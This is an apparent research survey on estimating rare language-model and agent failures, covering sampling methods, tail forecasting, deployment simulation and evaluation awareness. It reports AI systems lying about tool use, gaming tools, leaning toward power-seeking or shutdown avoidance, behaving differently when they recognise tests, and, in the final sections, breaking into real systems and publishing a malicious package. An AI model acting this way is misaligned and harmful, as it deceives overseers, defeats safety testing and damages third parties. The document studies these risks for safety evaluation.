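OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a 1.3% probability of exceeding 20,000 tokens. In nearly all these cases, the model used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. The Sonnet figures partly reflect the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts before the model could answer.

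Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against direct sampling for four combinations of model, prompt distribution and behavior. They ran RareTrap five times on each combination, and for all four the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They don't claim that RareTrap is accurate for much rarer events, and they note that ties in the score, such as several answers of equal length, can bias the result. In one variant with fewer random numbers, the level stopped rising for a while and the run ended after 5,500 prompts without an estimate.

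The prompt distribution strongly affected the results. Replacing the auxiliary model changed the mix of gibberish and, according to the paper, shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The largest change in its tables is 59-fold, for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, which exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary but on only 0.93% of those built from another model's. With the same auxiliary model, estimates for ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

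Testers can use these figures to compare models on the same prompts. The figures don't measure how often users will see overlong answers, since few users type gibberish. Estimating that would require realistic prompts, which are harder to vary than a list of random numbers.

### Low probability estimation

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, named this line of research low probability estimation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines it as estimating the probability that a random input makes a model's output have some property, when direct sampling would almost never produce such an output. Other researchers had studied the problem in image recognition, and Wu and Hilton extended it to language models. In their setup, the model always chooses its most likely output, so only the input is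 random.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" built a benchmark with known probabilities. For three very small language models and eight kinds of random text, it ran more than four billion inputs and recorded how often the model predicted each token. It then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate those probabilities.

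Two of their methods use importance sampling, searching for inputs that make the target token more likely and weighting the results. Two others, called activation extrapolation, do not search for such inputs. The better of these splits the model's final activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible pairing. This turns 65,536 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones, enough to estimate the probability of events that appear in none of the real samples.

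Importance sampling was more accurate than the alternative, and both were more accurate than direct sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue the alternative, because importance sampling on inputs has to find at least one input that causes the failure, which may be practically impossible. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. No search would find an input that produces a particular code, but anyone can estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret trigger phrase would present a similar obstacle, although the probability of misbehavior would be harder to estimate.

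Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark with a version of multilevel splitting that operates on activations instead of text. They found a different weakness in each method:

- Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero.
- Recombining activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.
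- Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Which method is best depends on how heavily the evaluation penalizes underestimates. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate P̂ of a true probability P with the formula

loss = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the estimates had to be adjusted using the known answers before they were scored. Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting won on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized heavily, recombining activations won because it mostly overestimated.

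For a limit on catastrophic behavior, underestimating the probability of failure is usually worse than overestimating it, which favors a method that errs high. But an estimator that was too high for most tokens on this benchmark may still be too low for a particular failure of another model. Overestimates can also lead to rejecting an agent that is within the limit. If a method typically overestimates a hundredfold, an agent would have to fail less than once in 100 million tasks to pass a limit of one in a million.

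Even the known answers on this benchmark are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in four billion inputs, which gives a standard error of 48%. Splitting on activations can also reach combinations of activations that no real text would produce.

More recent work from the Alignment Research Center tries to avoid sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output by calculating how the statistics of its activations change from layer to layer. According to Parulekar and Liu, the approach can beat sampling even for low-probability events. So far it applies to simple networks with random weights. Training gives a language model structure that random weights lack, including any hidden tendency to fail.

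### Extending the methods to agents

None of these studies estimates how often an agent fails over a task with many steps. Yang and colleagues cite agents that delete databases as motivation, but test their method on short texts. Angell and colleagues derive a formula for multi-turn conversations but don't try it.

Importance sampling gets harder as runs get longer, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its tokens. Suppose the probabilities that the altered and real models give each token of a failing run differ by a random 5% or so. Over 1,000 tokens, these differences multiply the number of samples needed by about 12. Over 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily produce in one task, they multiply it by about 70 billion. An alteration that affected only a few decisive steps would avoid most of this growth, but the tester would have to know in advance which steps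 those are.

The weight depends only on the agent's own tokens if the environment responds to a command in the same way whichever model issues it. The response then has the same probability under both models and cancels out.

Splitting looks more promising for agents, since it doesn't require the probability of a whole run, and many tasks have natural milestones. Suppose an agent can destroy a database only after it obtains administrator access and then connects to the live server. It obtains access in 1% of runs, connects in 1% of those, and destroys the database in 1% of those, or one run in a million overall. A tester could run the agent 1,000 times, save the roughly ten situations in which it obtained access, restart it from those 1,000 times in total, and do the same from the situations in which it connected. These 3,000 runs would give a standard error of about 55% of the estimate if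 the runs at each stage were independent. Direct sampling would need more than three million runs for the same precision.

The runs wouldn't be fully independent, because each later stage starts from only about ten situations. The tester also needs replicas of the whole system, including files, databases and any other software the agent has contacted, and must be able to restore them to a saved state. The milestones also have to cover every route to the failure. If the agent can also destroy the database through a faulty script that needs no special access, and does so once in 100,000 runs, the true failure rate is 11 times the estimate. The chance of seeing this happen in the first 1,000 runs is about 1%.

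| Method | Access needed | Source of randomness | Smallest probability checked against a known answer | Tried on multi-step agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling and activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Weights | Inputs | About 1 in a billion | No |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Weights | Inputs | About 1 in a billion | No |
| Importance sampling with an altered model (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Outputs | About 1 in 10,000 | No |
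| Importance sampling for rarer events (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | Outputs | About 1 in a billion | No |
| Step-by-step changes to an output (Dorman and colleagues) | Repeated generation and scoring of outputs | Outputs | About 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Activations | Outputs | About 1 in 80,000 | No |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and answers only | Inputs, plus outputs for the commercial models | No lower than 2 in 10,000 | No |

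## Extrapolating from near-failures to deployment scale

Importance sampling and splitting have to produce the failure many times during the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a method for cases where no test input makes the model fail often. The method measures the risk of each test input, tracks how the highest risks grow with the number of inputs, and extends that trend to a much larger deployment.

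A near-failure here is an input on which the failure itself has a small but measurable probability. For example, if a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, the one-in-10,000 chance that it complies is evidence about how it will handle similar requests. Milder harms don't count as near-failures, so a tester who wants to forecast database deletions has to measure the probability of deleting a database, not the number of misnamed files.

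### Fitting a line to the highest scores

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with sample size. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river levels. According to its central theorem, if the distribution of the largest of n independent values settles into a stable shape as n grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, only three shapes are possible. The Fréchet shape arises from heavy tails, in which the probability of extreme values falls off as slowly as a power law. The reverse-Weibull shape arises from many quantities with a hard ceiling. The Gumbel shape arises from lighter tails, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions.

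Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel shape. In the simplest case, an exponential tail, every tenfold increase in n raises the largest value by the same amount on average. Probabilities can't keep rising like this because they stop at 1, so the method first converts each per-input risk p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a risk of one in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, one in 1,000 has −1.93, and 50% has 0.37. The score has no upper limit. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of inputs that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores,

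log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The highest of 1,000 test scores counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, the second highest as two in 1,000, and so on. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten highest scores gives a and b. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one input in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print the last formula with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from their preceding line.

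Two points are enough to see how the forecast works. Suppose the riskiest input in 100 fails once in 10,000 samples, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 1,000. Then −log p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a reduction of a quarter. A straight line in ψ means that −log p shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of inputs | −log p for the riskiest | Risk of the riskiest |
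|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the riskiest input in 1,000 had produced failures twice as often, the forecast for a million inputs would be 15%, and if it had produced them half as often, the forecast would be 1.4%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but those points are the ten highest scores, which are also the most variable in the test.

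The theoretical case for a straight line is weak. Jones and colleagues point to the scaling laws of language-model training, in which the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They suggest that searching through more inputs for the riskiest one resembles using more computing power. This is only an analogy, and even the Gumbel shape doesn't guarantee a straight line at practical sample sizes. The method therefore has to be judged by how accurately it predicts.

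### Three quantities to forecast

The line can answer three different questions about a deployment of n inputs. The last column applies them to the example:

| Quantity | Definition | Forecast for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest per-input risk among n inputs | 5% for a million inputs |
| Behavior frequency | Share of inputs whose risk exceeds a threshold | 1 in 6.6 million, for a threshold of 10% |
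| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each input once | Over 99% for a million inputs |

Aggregate risk can be close to 100% even when the riskiest input fails only 5% of the time. In the example, the riskiest 1% of inputs would together cause about five failures per million inputs, and very few of those would come from the single riskiest input.

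Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker can find the riskiest input and send it repeatedly. Behavior frequency suits products that always return the model's most likely output, because the model then chooses the worse of two options exactly when that option's probability exceeds 50%. A limit on the average failure probability per task corresponds to aggregate risk.

### Forecasts of misuse

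Jones and colleagues began by forecasting whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances. For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 questions designed to draw out the information. They then measured the probability that a model would answer with one specific harmful sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, so they could compare every forecast with the true value.

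They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 questions and forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, from before their training as assistants. As a baseline, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, not just the highest. They measured average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

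| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

To forecast behavior frequency, they used the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence. They made forecasts only when inputs above the threshold were too rare to be expected in the test. The line's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, and the baseline's by a factor of several thousand. Small errors in the baseline's estimates of the highest scores became huge errors in its estimates of how often such scores occur.

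Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was still about 50-fold, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. More test questions made the forecasts more accurate. With 1,000 questions, the error ranged from 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, depending on deployment size. With 100 questions and a deployment of 10,000, the line did no better than the baseline.

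The line still underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, though the baseline did so in 72%. Underestimating is the worse error in a safety test because it makes the model look safer than it is.

Measuring one specific sentence ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 questions and counted those containing the key word. Forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When the highest risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast exceeded 50% three times out of four. However, the experiment covered only fairly common failures, because 500 samples can't reliably detect a risk much below one in 500.

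### Forecasts of power-seeking

The second set of experiments concerned choices a developer wouldn't want an AI system to make. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write multiple-choice questions about power-seeking (41 questions), avoiding shutdown (33) and copying the model's weights or important information elsewhere (33). In one question, the model chooses between analyzing data for a government agency's existing policies and creating new policies that shape how the agency governs.

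The researchers used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They forecast the highest probability with which any system prompt would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make the undesirable choice. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. On questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline, so the advantage was smaller in the cases that most need a forecast.

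A model's quiz answers also might not match what it does with real tools, whether it picks the power-seeking option or the harmless one.

No test in either set of experiments extrapolated more than about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of inputs, because on a logarithmic scale that means extending the line only somewhat further. But the trend is more likely to depart from a straight line over a longer range.

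The scores are also hard to measure for agents. A catastrophic action may take dozens of steps and have many variants, so a single pass through the model can't give its probability. Detecting a risk of one in 10,000 by direct sampling takes about 10,000 runs per task, or ten million runs for 1,000 tasks, which is more than the three million clean runs needed to confirm a limit of one in a million directly. A tester can save runs by dropping tasks that are clearly not among the riskiest, or by using importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues did for their forecasts.

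### Why the forecast misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a revised version of their *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where the errors come from. For the highest score in a deployment,

forecast − actual = T + C − G + a remainder

T is the rank term, C the curvature term and G the occupancy term.

The rank term arises because the method treats the rarity of the highest test scores as known. It places the highest of 1,000 scores at about one in 1,000, but the true rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. It places the third highest at one in 334, while the corresponding average is about one in 400. The method therefore assigns the top scores too narrow a range of rarity, which makes the fitted line rise too fast.

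As a result, the forecast tends to be too high even when the true tail is perfectly straight. With ten scores and a thousandfold extrapolation, the average forecast is about right for a deployment almost ten times as large as the real one. In the worked example, the forecast would be about 11% instead of 5%. This bias fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low in well under half of cases.

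Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias exactly but can't remove the random scatter, which is larger. For a test of 44 inputs and a deployment of 891, the standard deviation of the rank term is about three times its average.

The curvature term appears when the tail bends. In the worked example, −log p shrinks by 25% with each tenfold increase, and the forecast that the riskiest input in a million will fail 5% of the time is based on that rate continuing. The input would actually fail 1.5% of the time if the next three reductions were 20%, 15% and 10%, and 15% of the time if they were 30%, 35% and 40%.

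The occupancy term is the most dangerous, because it always pushes the forecast below the truth. It arises when the deployment contains a rare kind of high-risk input that the test set happens to lack. If a fraction ε of inputs are of this kind, the probability that a test of M inputs misses them all and a deployment of N inputs includes at least one is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If a kind of input makes up one in 100,000 inputs, there is a 99% chance that it will be absent from a test of 1,000 inputs but appear in a deployment of a million. When that happens, the line fitted to the test results describes only the other inputs.

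### Real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum looked for these errors in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For 85,601 prompts labeled toxic in the dataset, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They fitted the line to 44 prompts at a time.

The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The factor was smallest for Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and largest for the 27-billion-parameter version, but larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. These figures overstate the typical error because they use the worst deployment size for each model.

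In a separate analysis of WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. They did this for the length of the reply, its toxicity, the probability of an offensive first word, and how unpredictable the text was to a small model. The average forecast was too high for all four scores. One likely reason is that some scores have a ceiling, so the real tail flattens while the extrapolated line keeps rising.

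The direction of the error also changed with the size of the test. For offensive first words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. The model was the same each time, and the deployment was always ten times as large as the test. A tester therefore can't treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

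A developer can also make forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Schwarzer and Niekum did this with a method they call forecastability training. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, used the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the forecast error.

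A model could also become predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore excludes any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising an input's risk of failure.

One experiment used a password game in which the system prompt gave the model a secret password and told it never to reveal the password, and each user prompt was an attempt to extract it. About one prompt in 300 contained an attack that the researchers had optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one, so the original forecast was typically too low.

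Training reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, and the typical error fell from more than 50-fold to less than twofold. Ordinary safety training, which only minimized the probability of revealing the password, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both methods made the worst leak far less likely, so lowering every risk doesn't by itself make the highest one easier to forecast.

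In the other experiment, a small agent crossed a grid to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. The score was the agent's regret, the amount by which its expected reward fell short of the best possible. Forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, no better than training the agent to earn more reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts based on past errors, the reduction was a factor of 52 with forecastability training and 26 with reward training.

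In the first attempts on real prompts, most of the models' replies turned into strings of asterisks. A version of the training that keeps the model close to its original behavior reduced the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. The trained models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

Training against a score may also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

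The more basic limitation is that the training sets contained the rare failures. The training data for the password game included optimized attacks, and the data for the grid included layouts full of traps. The researchers tested only new examples of the same kinds. A developer who has such examples can train a model whose risks are easier to forecast from small tests, but these experiments give no evidence that the training would help with a kind of failure the developer has never seen.

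### Whether catastrophes lie on the same line

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a thermocline, a layer in which the temperature drops sharply. Readings above it fit a smooth trend that doesn't predict the drop.

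Extrapolating from an agent's near-failures to catastrophes is reasonable if the tasks that lead to each differ only in degree. Suppose an agent sometimes mistakes a live database for a test copy and deletes it. The mistake is more likely if the server has a misleading name, the documentation is out of date, or the user is in a hurry to free up space. Many tasks have one of these features, fewer have two, and very few have all three. The riskiest task in a million is then a more extreme version of the riskiest in 1,000.

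Even then, the shape of the tail is uncertain. If the scores were the sum of many small influences, they would be roughly normal, and a straight line would forecast too high a risk. But the baseline that Jones and colleagues used assumes normal scores, and it underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, so the real tails were often heavier than normal.

Now suppose the agent also runs a cleanup script that reads a folder name from a settings file. In one task in 100,000, that setting is blank and the script deletes everything on the server. The risk from this script is almost 100% on those tasks and almost zero on all others. There are no near-failures to measure, because the setting is either blank or filled in.

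If this agent also has the graded weakness from the worked example, a test of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly give the same ten highest scores as before. The forecast worst-query risk for a million tasks is therefore still 5%, but the true figure is close to 100%. The blank setting would add ten catastrophes to the five or so from the riskiest 1% of other tasks. Fitting the line differently wouldn't help, because the scores contain no information about the script.

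A larger test helps only if it includes a blank setting, and it would need about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The agent would then fail outright, and the tester would discover the problem without extrapolating. The line therefore doesn't help predict a failure with a single trigger, because it gives no information about that failure until the test includes the trigger.

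It is unclear which of the two descriptions fits the catastrophes people worry about most. Neither study tried the method on a language model using real tools. Mistakes of judgment are plausibly graded, while software faults and failures set off by hidden trigger phrases are plausibly not. A model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it would be an extreme case of the second kind, because no test it recognizes would trigger the misbehavior.

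Testers can partly check which kind they have. They can read the ten riskiest tasks to see whether the failures have the same cause as the catastrophe they fear. They can also fit separate lines to different types of task, since a line through a mixture may describe only the most common type. If they suspect that a particular condition causes failures, they can create tasks that meet it. A hundred tasks with blank settings, for example, would expose the faulty script. They can then multiply the failure rate on those tasks by how often the condition occurs in real use to estimate how often it will cause failures.

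Neither these checks nor a comparison of the test inputs with real traffic as a whole can find a condition that nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any chosen amount in the score that one input in N exceeds, provided N is large enough. In their construction, about two inputs in every N account for the entire difference.

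## Why failure rates in tests and in deployment differ

The methods described so far estimate how often an agent fails in tests, but the limit on acceptable failures applies to deployment. In deployment, the tasks differ from those in the tests, some users are attackers, and the model may behave differently because it no longer treats the situation as a test. The most direct way to narrow the gap is to test a new model on tasks taken from real use of the previous one.

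### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
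3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehavior, in this case a language model with written instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare.

They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concerned conduct such as inventing facts. Four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 turned out as follows, in cases per 100,000 replies:

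| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. But its forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search.

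Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as predictions gives about 0.87.

A formal comparison gave a similar result. The forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories but had no significant advantage overall (p = 0.66, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable about two times in three). They were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can identify those categories only after release.

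The simulation outperformed one of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses real prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts can't be used directly as estimates of deployment rates. GPT-5.1 produced harassment on 29.4% of them, but in only 0.07% of real replies. They can also get the direction of a change wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on these prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in real use. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the test prompts. However, most of these cases are retrospective, and the researchers improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before seeing its real rates.

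To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own earlier conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed the suspected cause.

Better software would not make the method sensitive to very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate the method can practically detect at about one in 200,000 messages. Discovering a new kind of misbehavior takes more data. The researchers assumed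 that their audit would detect any behavior that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, only behaviors more common than about one in 35,000 reliably appear that often.

The ChatGPT data also excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex, and software that calls the models directly, where many of the most dangerous permissions are likely to be.

Developers can put a confidence bound on a simulation's sampling error, as in any other test, but not on the error caused by imperfect replay, which they have to judge from past misses. Even if 21-fold were the largest miss in all 60 comparisons, and the comparisons were independent, a developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that larger misses occur at most about 5% of the time. All 60 comparisons also involved events more common than a catastrophe should be.

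### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on files, servers and websites that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the results of tool calls, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees.

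The researchers gave the simulator the record of the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then had another model try to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these extra resources, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had all of them. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

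Replaying recorded runs with a new model and simulated results provides good evidence about common misbehavior but much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a simulated result can be plausible and still wrong. Suppose one real server in 100,000 has a blank setting that makes a cleanup script delete everything. A simulator that produces typical results will fill in the setting, so the deletion will never happen in the test. The record of the original run is also less useful once the new model takes a different path, which may well happen when something goes wrong.

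Running commands in real copies of the code and servers reduces this error. The simulation can't provide a bound on the remaining error, because that depends on how the real systems would have responded.

### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its belief, that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs of awareness:

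| GPT-5.2 | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies the record as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

Many clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found the same ability in 12 models. Given one record of a test and one of real use, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

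A model that acts on this ability breaks the statistics of testing. Let s be the share of test tasks that it recognizes, p_T its failure rate on tasks it takes for tests, and p_R its failure rate on tasks it takes for real. Then

measured failure rate = s × p_T + (1 − s) × p_R

Suppose an agent never fails on tasks it classifies as tests, but fails on one in 10,000 of the tasks it classifies as real. If it recognizes 99% of test tasks as tests, its measured failure rate is one in a million. If it classifies 95% of deployment tasks as real, its failure rate in deployment is 95 in a million.

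If the model recognizes 99% of tests as tests, three million tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 30,000 would if it recognized none. That supports a bound of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Calculating even this weaker bound requires knowing the recognition rate and assuming that the model recognizes dangerous tasks as tests no more often than other tasks.

Evidence on whether models act on their awareness of being tested is mixed. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied 18.0% of the time on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations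 of being tested and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehavior. A similar intervention in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did not increase the measured behavior in either of two models. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Sonnet 5.

These studies can detect changes of a few percentage points. The agent in the example changes its failure rate by 0.01 percentage points. None of the studies could detect that change, but it is 100 times a limit of one in a million.

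Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to tell whether it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the activations of six open models could be used to distinguish tests from real prompts, but barely predicted whether a model would mention a test (correlation below 0.19). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such mentions in tests and real traffic, but cautions that their absence doesn't show that a model is unaware of being tested.

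Replaying real traffic is the best available remedy, though the replayed conversations may still contain signs of a test. Li and colleagues found that every model they used as a judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than others, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. The similar recognition rates for real and replayed traffic are also averages, which would hardly change if a model recognized only tasks with simulated production databases, and those tasks matter most. The developer therefore cannot bound the remaining error without showing that the model behaves the same when it recognizes a test.

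### When a model takes the real world for a test

An agent that mistakes reality for a test can also be dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

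Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when that evidence was unambiguous.

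Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time. For this model, permission mattered more than whether the target was real. The rate was 67% with an added registration record showing that the business was years old, 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator.

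Such behavior can occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorized actions.

Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to convert into deployment rates. In every harmful run, the model correctly described some part of the situation as fake. If the newer models would behave well whenever they faced real systems, 33% is far too high as an estimate of their deployment rate. If they would dismiss evidence that the systems were real, as Mythos 5 did, it could be about right for similar situations. Nobody knows how often such situations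 arise in ordinary use, and the simulation software was set up to provoke misbehavior.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. None had combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a cybersecurity exercise that the model couldn't solve within its permitted scope. Training may also have contributed, because many training environments are simulations and models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

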